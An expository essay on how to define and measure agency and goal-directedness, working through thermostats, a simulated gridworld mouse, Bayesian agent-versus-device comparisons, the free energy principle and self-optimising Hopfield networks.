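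Conant and Ashby call regulation by error, which is how a thermostat works, "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because an error has to occur before anything can correct it. Part of a cow's brain also works this way, producing more heat when the blood cools. But if cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold air itself, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. The thermostat has no such sensors, so it can never eliminate the swing between 19 and 20 °C. Conant and Ashby think their theorem extends to regulation by error, but with a weaker relation between regulator and system.

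The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a thermostat contains a model, and people who agree on how the thermostat works still disagree about this. Some say the model is in the wiring. The circuit turns the heating on when the room is cold, which works only because heaters warm rooms, so the engineers have built a fact about the room into the device. Natural selection could build facts into an organism in the same way. Others say only the engineer has a model, because the engineer can predict how a second window would affect the room, while the thermostat makes no predictions at all.

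Kennaway's comparison of the thermostat with a controller that measures only the weather outside favours the second view. To keep the room at 20 °C, that controller would have to account for how well the walls conduct heat, how powerful the boiler is, and how many people and pets are in the room. A thermostat can use feedback instead of a model of these factors, because their effects show up in the room temperature it measures. Its wiring does encode one fact, that the heater raises the temperature, but the thermostat can't revise that fact or infer anything else from it.

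Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, explain why both descriptions are available. They treat the regulator and its environment as two machines that affect each other step by step. An observer chooses a good set of combined states that count as success, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The regulator is good if some of these combined states form a group that the two machines never leave once they are in it. We can then say that the regulator, in each of its states, believes the environment is in one of the states that the group pairs with that regulator state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently, meaning that each new belief allows for every state of the environment that the old belief, the action and the latest reading leave possible.

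Suppose a thermostat has a single threshold at 19.5 °C, and that between readings the room warms by at most half a degree when the heating is on and cools by at most half a degree when it is off. Once the room is between 19 and 20 °C and the switch is in the matching position, the temperature stays in that range, with "on" corresponding to 19 to 19.5 °C and "off" to 19.5 to 20 °C. An observer can therefore say that a thermostat in the "on" position believes the room is in the lower half of the range, and that it changes that belief when a reading crosses the threshold.

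Under the same theorem, a doorstop can also be interpreted as having beliefs. It has only one state, so it has only one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They put a detective at the other extreme, whose beliefs change in complicated ways with each new clue. The thermostat, with two possible beliefs, is much closer to the doorstop. Its beliefs also depend on the observer as much as on the device, and so does the good set, which might come from a designer's specification or a biologist's hypothesis about how an organism evolved.

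### Swapping the heater for a cooler

One way to test whether the device has a goal, or only a fixed response that happens to suit its surroundings, is to change what the response does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it acts, if its actions affected the world differently. A company would set a different price if its customers cared more about price and the company knew it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, so the rock is not an agent.

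To make this testable, Kenton and colleagues separate the value of each variable from the mechanism that produces it. In a heated room, one variable is the position of the switch, and its mechanism is the rule "on at 19 °C, off at 20 °C". Another is the temperature, and its mechanism is how the room responds to the switch. An experimenter changes how the room responds and checks whether the rule for the switch changes too. If it does, the experimenter disconnects the switch so that it no longer affects the room, and varies the room's behaviour again. If the rule now stays the same, it changed earlier because of the switch's effect on the room, and the switch counts as a decision. A similar check identifies the goal. If people stop adjusting the rule once temperature no longer affects their comfort, they cared about comfort, and temperature was only a means to it.

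If a cooler replaces the heater and the thermostat stays the same, the thermostat switches the cooler on when the room drops to 19 °C. The room gets colder, so the reading stays below 20 °C and the cooler never turns off. If the cooler can keep the room 15 degrees colder than the air outside, then on a 7 °C day the room ends up at −8 °C. The negative feedback has become positive, but the thermostat still follows the same rule, so by this definition it is not an agent.

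The swap also shows what attributing desires to the thermostat adds to a description of its mechanism. If we say that it wants the room to be warm and has accurate beliefs about its equipment, we will predict that it turns the cooler off. From the circuit diagram, we can correctly predict that it won't. Adding that the thermostat mistakes the cooler for a heater would make the description fit, but no evidence could change that belief, and we would have chosen it to match what we already knew, as with Dennett's lectern.

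The result changes if the people who designed the thermostat are part of the system. If they had known it would control a cooler, they would have wired it to switch on when the room was too warm. Because the designers would have changed the rule in response to its effects, Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They acknowledge that including the process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

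A timer that reversed the thermostat's rule whenever the temperature had moved the wrong way for an hour would let the device adapt to the cooler without its designers' help. It still could not adapt if someone moved its sensor to another room. It seems better to ask how many such changes a system can cope with than to give a single verdict. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who develop the same causal approach, treat adaptation as a matter of degree that depends on how fast, how well and to how many kinds of change a system adapts. They also consider how many options and how much influence it has. They rank a person above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, so the thermostat is still on the scale, but low.

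The verdict also depends on which variables we choose, as Kenton and colleagues admit. If we describe the policy of the ball from the previous section as "roll downhill", reshaping the ground doesn't change the policy. But if we treat the place where the ball comes to rest as its decision and the height of that place as the outcome, reshaping the ground changes the decision. On level ground, where its position makes no difference to its height, the ball would stop responding. It therefore seems to pass both checks and count as an agent that prefers low places. We could rule this out by saying that a ball doesn't really decide where to stop, but that would assume the answer the test was meant to provide.

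### Designers, natural selection and training

Natural selection also fits systems to outcomes, as human designers do. Variants that do well in their surroundings leave more descendants, and if the surroundings change, different variants do well. MacDermott and colleagues compare a person who puts on a coat in the cold with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. They use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. The thermostat adapts in none of these ways, but its designers can adapt in the last three.

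Training by gradient descent is a third such process. Suppose a small neural network controls a room's temperature, and a training procedure penalises it whenever the room is outside the range from 19 to 20 °C. If the network is attached to a heater, it learns to switch it on in the cold, but if it is attached to a cooler, the gradients are different and it learns to switch it on in the heat. Once training stops, the network can no longer adapt, just like the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, as an agent, but not, in general, the finished policy. This reverses the usual way of speaking, in which the trained system may be an agent and gradient descent is only the method that produced it.

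If the agent is always the process that set the goal, then the thermostat's goal belongs entirely to its designers, and its switching is something they do at a distance. That seems reasonable for a thermostat, but less so for an animal with an inherited reflex, because the reflex would be an act of natural selection, which has no senses or plans and takes generations to respond. A machine that skilfully pursued some outcome for years after its training ended would also not count as an agent during that time.

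The opposite view is that only a device's present workings matter, not its history. On this view, a working thermostat thrown together by a storm is equivalent to one from a factory, because both would hold a room at the same temperature. Those workings are enough to predict what either device will do next. But without a history, it is hard to say which of a device's effects is its goal. A thermostat warms the room, clicks, and adds to the fuel bill. We count warming the room as its purpose and the others as side effects because we know what its designers wanted.

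Counting the process and the product together solves that problem, but many other pairs then pass the test too. A plumber who blocks a pipe with a rock would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together pass, and so do a carpenter and a doorstop. In both cases the person does all the adapting, whereas a thermostat does some of it itself. Its designers decided what to control and which way to push it, and its owner chose the temperature, but the device adjusts the heating without any of them knowing how cold the night will be.

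Dividing the work between the training process and the trained system is more informative than choosing between them, because it shows which changes each can handle. A network whose weights no longer change can still adjust its behaviour to new circumstances if training has produced a rule for doing so. MacDermott and colleagues note, for example, that language models can learn from the text a user gives them. Testing a trained network would show whether it could cope with a swap like that of heater and cooler.

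### A goal without appraisal

Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes the thermostat for a different reason. It presents a theory of agency for AI assistants that stay with a person and act on their behalf, and it requires any agent to have five things, at least in part: standing commitments, perception of its situation, appraisal of what matters, selection of behaviour within constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. Appraisal means judging how much the present situation matters, given the agent's commitments, the risks and its own uncertainty. For example, an assistant that notices a system failure at work and a message about an injured child has to judge which comes first, and whether to interrupt at all.

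A thermostat makes no such judgement. Its threshold is fixed, and its wiring produces the same response to every reading below that threshold. Ferreira grants that negative feedback explains how a system pursues a target once it has one. Feedback doesn't explain how one target rather than another comes to matter, or when doing nothing would be better.

For Ferreira, having a goal set by someone else doesn't disqualify the thermostat from being an agent. An agent can take its goals from its makers, its training or another person, as an employee does when carrying out someone else's instructions. The agent is "delegated" if someone keeps the authority to revoke its task, and autonomous if nobody does. The thermostat's set point meets Ferreira's minimal definition of a mandate, because a person uses it to give the device a task and can change or cancel that task at will. But having a mandate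 doesn't make something an agent, so Ferreira calls the thermostat a delegated system rather than a delegated agent.

The appraisal requirement is harder to apply to slightly better thermostats. One might let the room cool when nobody is home, accept a wider temperature range when electricity is expensive, and ignore both rules if the pipes are about to freeze. It would be weighing several considerations, though its designers chose all the weights. Since Ferreira allows the five elements to be present only in part, it is unclear whether this device has a little appraisal or none. The definition easily separates an ordinary thermostat from a personal assistant, but it is less useful for deciding where between them agency begins.

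The definitions also classify the ordinary thermostat differently. Rosenblueth and colleagues consider it purposeful together with its boiler, because the gap between the actual and set temperatures controls what it does. Virgo and colleagues allow an observer to treat it as an agent with beliefs, though nearly trivial ones, and MacDermott and colleagues give it a low degree of agency. Levin and Resnik, who write about goals in biology, also call it an agent. Kenton and colleagues do so only when its designers are part of the system, because without them it couldn't adapt if the boiler were replaced with a cooler. Ferreira doesn't call it an agent, because it appraises nothing. None of these verdicts depends on somebody else having chosen the temperature. That matters mainly to those who require an agent to have norms of its own, which a system might get by having to keep itself in existence.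 A thermostat that lets the room freeze has failed by its owner's standard but loses nothing itself.

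## A simulated mouse and a stone: measuring goal-directedness from outside

Swapping a thermostat's heater for a cooler gives only a yes-or-no verdict, and someone must first decide which parts of the system count as rules and which as events. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that avoids both limitations. Its example is a simulated mouse in the middle of a gridworld, a board of squares used for simple software experiments. A block of cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is, goes one way or the other, and either gets it or doesn't. The mouse is only a table giving the probability of each move. It has no hunger we could check for, so we have to judge its goal-directedness from its behavior.

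### Doing better than chance

The score builds on Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system if this helps us predict its behaviour. We pick a goal, such as getting the cheese, and work out how a mouse with that goal would behave. A clumsy mouse can want cheese as much as a skilful one, so we need a model mouse for every possible level of success. At each level, we use the most random way of choosing that achieves it, so that we assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and its competence. We then take whichever model predicts the real mouse best, and compare it with a model that picks every option equally often:

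score = average of [log q − log (1/n)]

Here q is the probability that the best model assigned to the choice the mouse made, and n is the number of options. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. For a series of choices, we add the scores.

At a junction with two exits, the model mice differ only in how often they take the exit with the cheese. If the real mouse takes it with probability p, so does the best model, and the score is

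1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, because the best model gives each of its choices a probability of 1, while chance gives each ½. A mouse that goes there 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.53 bits, and one that goes there half the time scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their maximum for this junction is 0.69, which equals 1 bit. For a mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, they calculate 0.19, or about 0.28 bits, which matches the formula above.

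Each additional bit doubles the odds that the mouse is pursuing the goal rather than choosing at random. If the mouse chooses the cheese at ten junctions in a row, it scores 10 bits, and its behaviour is 1,024 times as likely under the best model as under random choice. Longer tasks allow higher scores, so a high score may only mean that the system had many choices to make.

A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable but scores 0 when the goal is to get the cheese. It gets the cheese half the time, and no model of a cheese-seeker predicts its moves better than chance. If we change the goal to leaving by the left exit, the same mouse gets the full score.

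| Behaviour at the junction | Score for getting the cheese (bits) | Score for leaving by the left exit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 1 |

The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as the one that always takes it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because the score reflects how unlikely it is that the result was an accident. They mention that we could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

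They also tested the measure on a board of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the program towards it. The more often the program moved at random, the lower it scored. In another test, the program played perfectly while they enlarged the goal from one square to four. Its score for reaching the goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 (in natural logarithms), because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. But when they used a neural network to find the goal that best explained the moves, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one explained its behaviour better.

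### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They begin with three variations on the mouse example. In the first, the grid contains no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so its behaviour is both random and the best it can do. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it counts every agent as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

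This would follow from an informal version of the definition, on which a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it pursues the goal. But the score depends on how much better than chance the prediction is. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. In the empty grid, every policy has the same result, and the most random policy with that result is to choose at random. The best model is therefore identical to chance, and the mouse scores 0 whatever it does.

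Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this result covers the black hole, since the mouse's choice does affect its route and we could draw the causal diagram in different ways. But the reasoning behind the proof still applies, because it requires only that all policies do equally well, and they do if the goal is simply to end up in the black hole. If the goal were to get there quickly and one route were shorter, the mouse could score above 0, but then its choice would affect how well it achieved the goal.

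Their other reply is that 0 is also the highest possible score in these cases. All behaviours tie, so the score doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is true, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean the goal is absent. But the complaint about permissiveness was that the measure finds goals where there are none, and here it seems to miss goals that exist. A mouse that would run to any cheese it saw gets the same score in an empty grid as a stone. Rajcic and Søgaard point to later work by Tom Everitt and colleagues that separates ability from willingness by first testing what a system can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow.

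The stone's score depends on which options we list for it. If staying put is its only option, it scores log 1, which is 0. If we list left, right and stay, as we would for a mouse, it scores about 0.58 bits for the goal of getting the cheese, more than the mouse that gets it nine times in ten. This is because staying put is one of the two ways to miss the cheese, so a model that avoids cheese gives staying put a probability of ½, while chance gives it only ⅓. Adding a minus sign would mark the stone as a cheese-avoider, which is no more sensible. We have to decide what a system could have done before we can score what it did, and we can't learn that from the stone's behaviour.

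### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard ask what exactly the goal is, even for an ordinary mouse with ordinary cheese. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. It is generally hard to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition added.

The score can't distinguish between goals that always go together in the situation we are testing. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the grid, the mouse scores the same for seeking cheese as for seeking yellow things. We could separate the two by putting a yellow sponge at one exit and white cheese at the other, but that would be a new experiment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system's score can change with its circumstances. They also prove that if a system affects an outcome only through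 an intermediate step, its score for the step is at least as high as its score for the outcome. For example, a mouse that eats in order to survive will score at least as high for eating as for surviving.

If the goal can depend on both the position of the cheese and the exit the mouse takes, every mouse with a fixed rule gets the full score, because some goal always fits its rule exactly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a system's goal-directedness towards its own actions. In their view, the score measures how much evidence of goal-directedness a chosen set of variables provides.

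Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse that competes for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it must work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's choice depends on the other's, and the causal models behind the score don't allow such loops. Methods from game theory can handle them, but the calculations grow exponentially. This limits where we can use the measure, but it doesn't affect the score of a mouse on its own.

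Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained other programs to identify the task from a network's weights. These programs did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that different weights can implement the same goal, though they allow that the programs may have been bad at finding the difference. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, and doesn't reveal a property the system has by itself.

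### Agents and devices

A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that follows the rule "go where the cheese is" get the same score, because the only alternative in the comparison is chance. A thermostat that always switches the right way would also get full marks. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a stronger rival. They describe a system as a device if a rule links its inputs to its outputs, and as an agent if it pursues a goal. Any system allows both descriptions, so they use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each is in light of the behaviour. If both start at 50 per cent,

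P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and D is the same probability averaged over all the rules. Averaging penalises overly flexible descriptions, because a set of rules that could produce almost any behaviour gives little probability to each.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go by reacting to the current position without looking ahead, is easier to describe as an agent, because its goal of winning takes a few words to state and its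 rule is a huge list of numbers.

Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They assumed that a device responds only to what is in the square in front of it and the direction of its last move, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. They also strongly favoured it when the triangle followed the walls. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by about 900 to one. They rose to about 100,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon only 36 steps away, because that balloon was so hard for a device to reach.

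Two other results depended on which descriptions were compared. When the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to another, the method favoured the agent description only if that description allowed for a change of goal. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device. Guessing at random among the four directions would have predicted the steps slightly better than either description, but the method didn't include that option.

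The same formulas apply to the mouse. Suppose it goes to the cheese at ten junctions, with the cheese on the left at five and on the right at five, and getting the cheese is the only goal we consider. The average probability of this behaviour is 1/11 for an agent and 1/36 for a device, which has to get its response right for each side separately. The odds are only about three to one in favour of an agent, although the same ten choices score 10 bits against chance. Most of that score is evidence that the mouse responds to the cheese, which a device can do too.

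The odds also depend on which rules we allow. If a device can be any computer program, it can be one that plans a route to a balloon. The agent description can then never beat the device description by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the program's planning part. Because the probability reflects the observer's knowledge and biases in this way, Orseau and colleagues call it subjective.

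### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from knowledge of how a machine works rather than from a comparison of predictions. They ask whether we can consistently treat its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as sensible decisions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the true state of the world but receives clues about it, and each action brings a reward that depends on that state. A machine solves a POMDP if its beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires after each clue and its output is always the best action given its current belief. This definition requires the best possible action, whereas Virgo and colleagues' doorstop and thermostat needed only the beliefs and a set of successful states.

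Suppose our mouse can sniff before it chooses, and each sniff points to the correct side 80 per cent of the time. A counter inside the mouse starts at 0, goes up by 1 when a sniff points left, and goes down by 1 when a sniff points right. The mouse goes left if the count reaches 2 and right if it reaches −2. We can read a count of 1 as the belief that the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the left, and a count of 2 as odds of 16 to 1. Each sniff that points left multiplies the odds by 4, as Bayes' rule requires, because a correct clue is four times as likely as a wrong one.

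Stopping at 2 is also the best policy if each sniff subtracts, say, a twentieth of the cheese's value from the mouse's reward. The average reward is then 0.79 of a cheese, compared with 0.75 if the mouse stopped at 1 and 0.74 if it waited until 3. Under this interpretation, the mouse has beliefs and a goal, and acts rationally on them. Biehl and Virgo use the word "agent" for the machine and the interpretation together.

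The definition requires the beliefs to be consistent but not correct. If a fan blew the smell of cheese into an empty grid, the mouse would still count as an agent that wants cheese, and would be wrong about where it was. This handles the grid without cheese better than a score does. But the definition also requires perfect reasoning, so it excludes any creature whose beliefs only roughly follow Bayes' rule.

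It is also very permissive. We can take any machine that follows a fixed rule, treat the hidden state of the world as a copy of the machine's own state, and reward the machine for doing whatever it does. Its beliefs are then always right and its actions always best. Even the stone counts as an agent that believes it is a stone and wants to stay where it is, much like Dennett's lectern. The mathematics allows this interpretation, so we need some other reason to reject it.

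### Choosing a reference frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and colleagues, the reference frame consists of extra choices of this kind. They examine, one by one, four properties that an earlier definition by Barandiaran and colleagues requires of an agent.

An agent has to be an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. We might count the stick as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on how the person is using it. In a program that learns with a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole network or around its last few layers, and the program's best policy can depend on which we choose.

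An agent also has to be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator. We need a causal model to draw this distinction in general, and the answer depends on the model's variables, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' test.

The agent must also have goals or norms. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything is compatible with any behaviour. We can exclude such goals only by adding a principle, such as requiring a goal to be simple or useful for prediction.

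Finally, an agent has to adapt. A program that always makes the same move in the same situation can still change its moves when the situation changes. It therefore adapts if we count any change in output, but not if we count only changes to the rule linking situations to moves.

### Arbitrary or only relative?

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but a quantity that depends on a frame isn't always arbitrary. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h, their velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Neither is the true velocity, but once we name the frame, everyone who measures correctly gets the same answer, and we can convert it to the other frame by adding or subtracting 100 km/h. The difference between two passengers' velocities is the same in both frames.

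The mouse's score is just as definite once we have named its options and the goal, but no formula could convert scores for one goal into scores for another. A mouse that tosses a coin and a mouse that always turns left both score 0 for getting the cheese, but they score 0 and 1 respectively for leaving by the left exit. Differences between mice aren't preserved either, since a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores higher than the left-turning mouse for getting the cheese but lower for leaving by the left exit.

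Some facts hold across frames. If we keep the same options, the coin-tossing mouse scores 0 for every possible goal. MacDermott and colleagues' result about intermediate steps also connects the scores for different goals, though it gives only a lower limit. Goal-directedness on this measure is therefore relative to a frame, but the frames are less closely connected than those of physics. It becomes arbitrary when someone says that a system is or isn't an agent without naming the frame, or picks the frame to get the verdict they want.

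*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defends a similar relative definition. It requires an agent to have states in which it can stay safe, to remain recognisable as the same thing, and to have actions that make a difference to something outside it. All three depend on how closely we look and over what period. The paper makes comparisons only where these choices match, which makes the comparisons fair but doesn't settle which choices to start from. Abel and colleagues also leave this question open, though they mention predictive power as one possible guide. By that standard some frames are better than others, since assuming that the left-turning mouse wants cheese predicts nothing.

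*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that approaches based on an observer's stance leave out how an action starts. It looks instead for laws at the level of the whole agent that let the agent determine what it does. The objection is fair if we want an explanation, since the mouse's score doesn't show what makes the mouse move. But MacDermott and colleagues offer the score as evidence that a system has a goal, and we can collect such evidence before we know the mechanism.

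### Inference everywhere

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from a theory of the brain, lets us describe a particularly broad range of systems as making inferences. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) starts by defining a separate thing as something with internal states and a boundary, where the inside and outside affect each other only through that boundary. For example, once we know how the surface temperature of a stone in a stream has changed, we learn nothing more about the water from the temperature of its core.

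But for each history of the surface's temperature, the core has a most likely temperature, and the water has a probability distribution over temperatures. We can pair the two, so that each core temperature corresponds to a distribution over water temperatures. If we call this distribution a belief, then the core changes its belief whenever the surface warms or cools, and the stone infers the temperature of the stream.

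Free energy measures how well such a belief accounts for what happens at the boundary. It is the sum of two quantities:

free energy = surprisal + mismatch

Improbable events have high surprisal. An event with a probability of ⅛, for example, has a surprisal of 3 bits. The mismatch is the distance between the belief and the one Bayes' rule would give, and it is 0 only if the two are the same. Lowering the free energy by changing the belief therefore makes the belief more accurate. Friston and colleagues show that things large enough for random fluctuations to be negligible follow paths that minimise free energy, so we can describe them as inferring what is outside them.

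The free energy principle covers so many systems because it assumes so little about them. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls it almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which by itself is not enough to work out how to throw a ball. Its reach may still be limited, since Aguilera and colleagues argue that it is uninformative about many physical systems. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts most of their derivations for the version that deals with states at a single moment, but expects a version based on whole paths over time to avoid the problem.

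If stones make inferences, inference can't be what distinguishes agents. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) acknowledges that its starting description fits small particles in a heat bath as well as people, then defines agency as the process of making and carrying out decisions. Friston and colleagues look for the difference in how a thing's actions affect its internal states. In what they call a strange particle, actions affect internal states only through the senses, so the particle has to infer its own actions along with the rest of the world, which makes it look autonomous. According to *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024), a particle can also infer that it is the one acting only if it has beliefs about its own beliefs.

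Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, propose reserving the agent's kind of goal-directedness for systems that plan. We can describe a cup of tea cooling to room temperature as minimising free energy, but the tea doesn't represent what would happen if it did something else. Beni and Friston say the same of evolution. Someone who adds cold milk to hot tea, by contrast, expects the milk to cool it and acts on that expectation. Such a person minimises expected free energy, the expected cost of an action minus the information it is likely to provide. Scalding one's tongue is a cost, and a careful sip provides information about whether the tea is still too hot. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) extends this to longer plans by adding up the expected free energy of each step.

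Others draw the line in a similar place. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats keeping oneself viable as goal-directedness, and requires an agent to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what will happen. Adlam and colleagues also require deliberation, and consider thermostats and cells to be agents only in a broad, metaphorical sense.

It is hard to tell which systems plan. Beni and Friston often write that a system looks as if it evaluates its options, and a simulated mouse that uses a table with two entries looks that way at a junction. It behaves exactly like a mouse that imagines both exits and chooses the one with the cheese. To tell the two apart, we could test the mouse in mazes it has never seen, where a table made for one junction would be no use, or we could inspect its internal workings.

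The mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the highest possible score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, and Orseau and colleagues' method rates it as somewhat more likely to be an agent than a device. Beni and Friston would not count it as an agent if it only looks up its moves, because then it doesn't plan. The stone scores 0 as long as staying put is its only option, and Orseau and colleagues find it easier to describe as a device. Beni and Friston would exclude it too, because it doesn't plan. Biehl and Virgo's definition can count both as agents, though interpreting the stone this way tells us nothing new about it. For Abel and colleagues, whether either is an agent depends on the frame someone chooses.

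## A network that learns from the states it settles into

Someone had to name the simulated mouse's goal before scoring it. Watson tries to avoid this choice by studying systems with many parts, each of which already has its own tendency. His main example is a neural network whose units pull one another towards agreement or disagreement, and which gets better over time at resolving the resulting conflicts.

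### Units that pull on one another

The physicist John Hopfield described this kind of network in 1982. Each unit is in one of two states, +1 or −1, and each pair of units has a link with a weight. A positive weight pulls the two units towards the same state, and a negative weight pulls them towards opposite states. The energy of the network is

E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j

Here s_i is the state of unit i, w_ij is the weight of the link between units i and j, and the sum runs over every pair once. A satisfied link lowers the energy by the size of its weight, and an unsatisfied one raises it by the same amount. The network settles by flipping one unit at a time, with each flip lowering the energy, until it reaches a local minimum, where no single flip can lower it further.

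*Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese, 2025) describes two established uses of Hopfield networks, memory and optimisation. To store pictures of the letters A and B, we set the weights by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the link between two units when they are in the same state and weakens it when they differ. Each letter then becomes a local minimum, and a network started from a smudged A settles into a clean one. In optimisation, the weights represent the constraints of a problem and the settled state is a solution, though often not the best one. When Hopfield and David Tank used a network to look for the shortest route through ten cities, it found one of the two shortest in about half of the trials.

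Four units are enough to show how a network gets stuck. Suppose units 1 and 2 have a link of weight 2, and so do units 3 and 4. The four links between these pairs each have weight 0.5. All the weights are positive, so every link is satisfied when all four units agree.

| State of the network | Number of such states | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| All four units agree (++++ or −−−−) | 2 | −6 |
| Each pair agrees, but the pairs differ (++−− or −−++) | 2 | −2 |
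| One pair agrees and the other does not | 8 | 0 |
| Neither pair agrees | 4 | 4 |

The state ++−− is a local minimum because flipping only one unit of a pair breaks a strong link and raises the energy to 0. Flipping both units of the pair would lower the energy to −6.

Suppose the network always makes the flip that lowers the energy most. From any state with energy 0, one flip leads to −2 and another to −6, so the network makes the second. The four states with energy 4 lead first to a state with energy 0 and then to −6. Of the 16 starting states, 14 end at −6, and only ++−− and −−++ stay at −2.

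### Settle, strengthen, shake

Watson, Buckley and Mills (2011), in *Optimisation in ‘Self-modelling’ Complex Adaptive Systems*, combine the two uses in a single network. The weights begin as the constraints of a problem, and the network settles from a random state. Each weight then changes slightly by Hebb's rule:

new w_ij = w_ij + α s_i s_j

The learning rate α (alpha) is a small positive number, so a link's weight rises by α if its units agree and falls by α if they don't. A disturbance then puts the units into a new random state without changing the weights, and the cycle starts again. Over many cycles, the weights come to store a memory of the states the network has settled into.

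Stronger links would lower the network's energy even if its states got no better. The experimenters therefore judge every state by the energy it would have with the original weights. In the terms Watson used for the ball, the original energy is the objective function, and the changing energy drives the system.

In the four-unit network, let L be the total learning, α times the number of rounds. The two units in each pair agree in every settled state, so the weights of the pair links grow to 2 + L. Units from different pairs agree in 14 out of 16 rounds on average and differ in the other 2, so the cross links average 0.5 + 0.75L. In ++−−, one pair link holds each unit in place while two cross links pull it the other way. The state is stable as long as 2 + L is greater than 1 + 1.5L, which means L must be less than 2. Once L exceeds 2, all 16 starting states lead to ++++ or −−−−.

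A network that starts in ++−− now flips one unit and then its partner. Under the original weights, its energy rises from −2 to 0 and then falls to −6. This is what Watson means by delayed gratification, which he compares to the psychological test that offers one marshmallow now or two later. He treats it as the mark of goal-directed behaviour, on the condition that the detour suits the landscape. This path meets that condition because it follows from weights that the network acquired by settling in that landscape.

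However, the network never moves to a higher energy under its current weights. Once L passes 2, the cross links gain as much per round as the pair links, so when L is 3, each of the six weights is about 5 or 3. With these weights, the energies along the same path are 2, 0 and −22, so the energy falls at each step. The delay appears only when we calculate the energies with the original weights, and nothing inside the network resists a temptation.

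Learning has to be slow for this to work. If α were 1 and the network happened to settle first in ++−−, the worse solution, the pair links would rise to 3 and the cross links would fall to −0.5. After that single round, 14 of the 16 starting states would lead to ++−− or −−++, and each further round would reinforce them.

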